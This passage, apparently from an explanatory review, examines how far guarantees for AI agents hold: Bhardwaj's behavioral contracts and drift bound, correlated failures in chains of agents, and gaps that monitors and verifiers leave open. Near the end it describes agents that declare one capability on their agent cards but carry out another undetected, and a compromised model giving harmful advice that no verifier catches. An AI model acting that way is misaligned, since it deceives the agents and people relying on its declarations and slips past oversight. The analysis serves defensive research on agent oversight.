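These systems' guarantees are partly checked and partly estimated. Software can check some rules exactly at each step, but *p* for future sessions has to be estimated from past ones. Rules about tone also need a judge. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged all twelve rules.

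Bhardwaj also gives a bound on drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its contract. The drift score *D* runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of broken rules with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from a reference. The model of drift is

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $\alpha$ is the natural rate of drift, $\gamma$ the strength of correction and the last term random noise. In the long run, the average settles at $\alpha/\gamma$. If behavior drifts by 0.02 per step and correction removes a fifth of the existing drift, the average is 0.1. The probability that *D* exceeds this average by more than $\eta$ is at most $e^{-\gamma\eta^2/\sigma^2}$.

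The theorem is correct about the equation, but whether real agents follow it is an empirical question. In sessions of twelve turns, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169. Bhardwaj takes such results as confirmation because drift stayed below an alert threshold. But the equation predicts that average drift levels off, and the measured drift was still higher at the end than before, so these sessions do not establish a limit. The paper presents the condition $\gamma > \alpha$ as a design rule, but it guarantees only an average drift below 1, and the score can never exceed 1 anyway.

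The main experiment compared agents with and without contracts in 420 sessions of financial advice, using seven models. Agents with contracts obeyed 97.3 percent of the hard rules, compared with 96.1 percent for the others, and the improvement was significant for two models. But agents with contracts also broke about 6.2 soft rules per session, compared with 0.1 for the others. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. This explanation is hard to accept, because the same evaluator later checked the sessions without contracts and still found almost no violations. Either the agents with contracts really broke more soft rules, or the two sets of scores are not comparable.

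Bhardwaj also found that two safety components that each worked alone, the contract and the cloud platform's content filter, interfered with each other. The contract's rules were part of the model's instructions, and words in them such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints" triggered the filter, which blocked 40 to 60 percent of legitimate sessions. Bhardwaj had to choose a less restrictive filter and soften the contract's wording.

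For chains of agents, Bhardwaj multiplies the agents' success rates, which assumes that they fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested that assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the correlation, but using one from another company had no detectable further benefit. As with the judges in Yang's study, a reviewer that uses the same model as the writer therefore adds much less protection than one would expect from its success rate alone.

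The paper also shows how to obtain a guarantee without assuming independence, by measuring how often agents succeed on the same tasks. For a chain of four agents, data on single agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of only 25 percent. Adding data on every group of three raised the guaranteed rate to 41 percent. The guarantee is an estimate, and it applies only to the tasks, models and arrangement that the researchers tested.

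### What remains unguaranteed

None of these systems can determine whether a permitted action is wise. The user's grant establishes who is responsible for the action, but not whether it will do harm. CONTINUITY would deliver the invitation to Ana even if the meeting were a mistake, and it would carry out a payment based on a false invoice that a trusted validator had approved.

The guarantee also largely excludes text. Zheng and Yang note that a compromised model can still give harmful advice, because the answer reaches the user without a tool call that a verifier could stop. Protecting against harmful answers still requires guards that judge meaning, whose miss rates are estimated. Information can also leak through an allowed field, such as the title of an invitation.

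Several calls that are each acceptable may also cause harm together. Iyer and Babu's gate checks one tool at a time, so it can miss this. *AgentCap* (2026) checks whether a new permission would form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in the same session, but someone has to list the forbidden combinations in advance.

Finally, a contract may be false from the start, in which case signature checks and comparisons will not reveal the error. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that agents often choose partners by reading their "agent cards", documents in which agents declare what they can do. An agent can declare one capability and carry out another without anything in the chain detecting it. Red Hat's AgentTrust looks for such mismatches by giving agents artificial tasks and examining records of what they did. As with any test, passing does not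 prove that the card is true.
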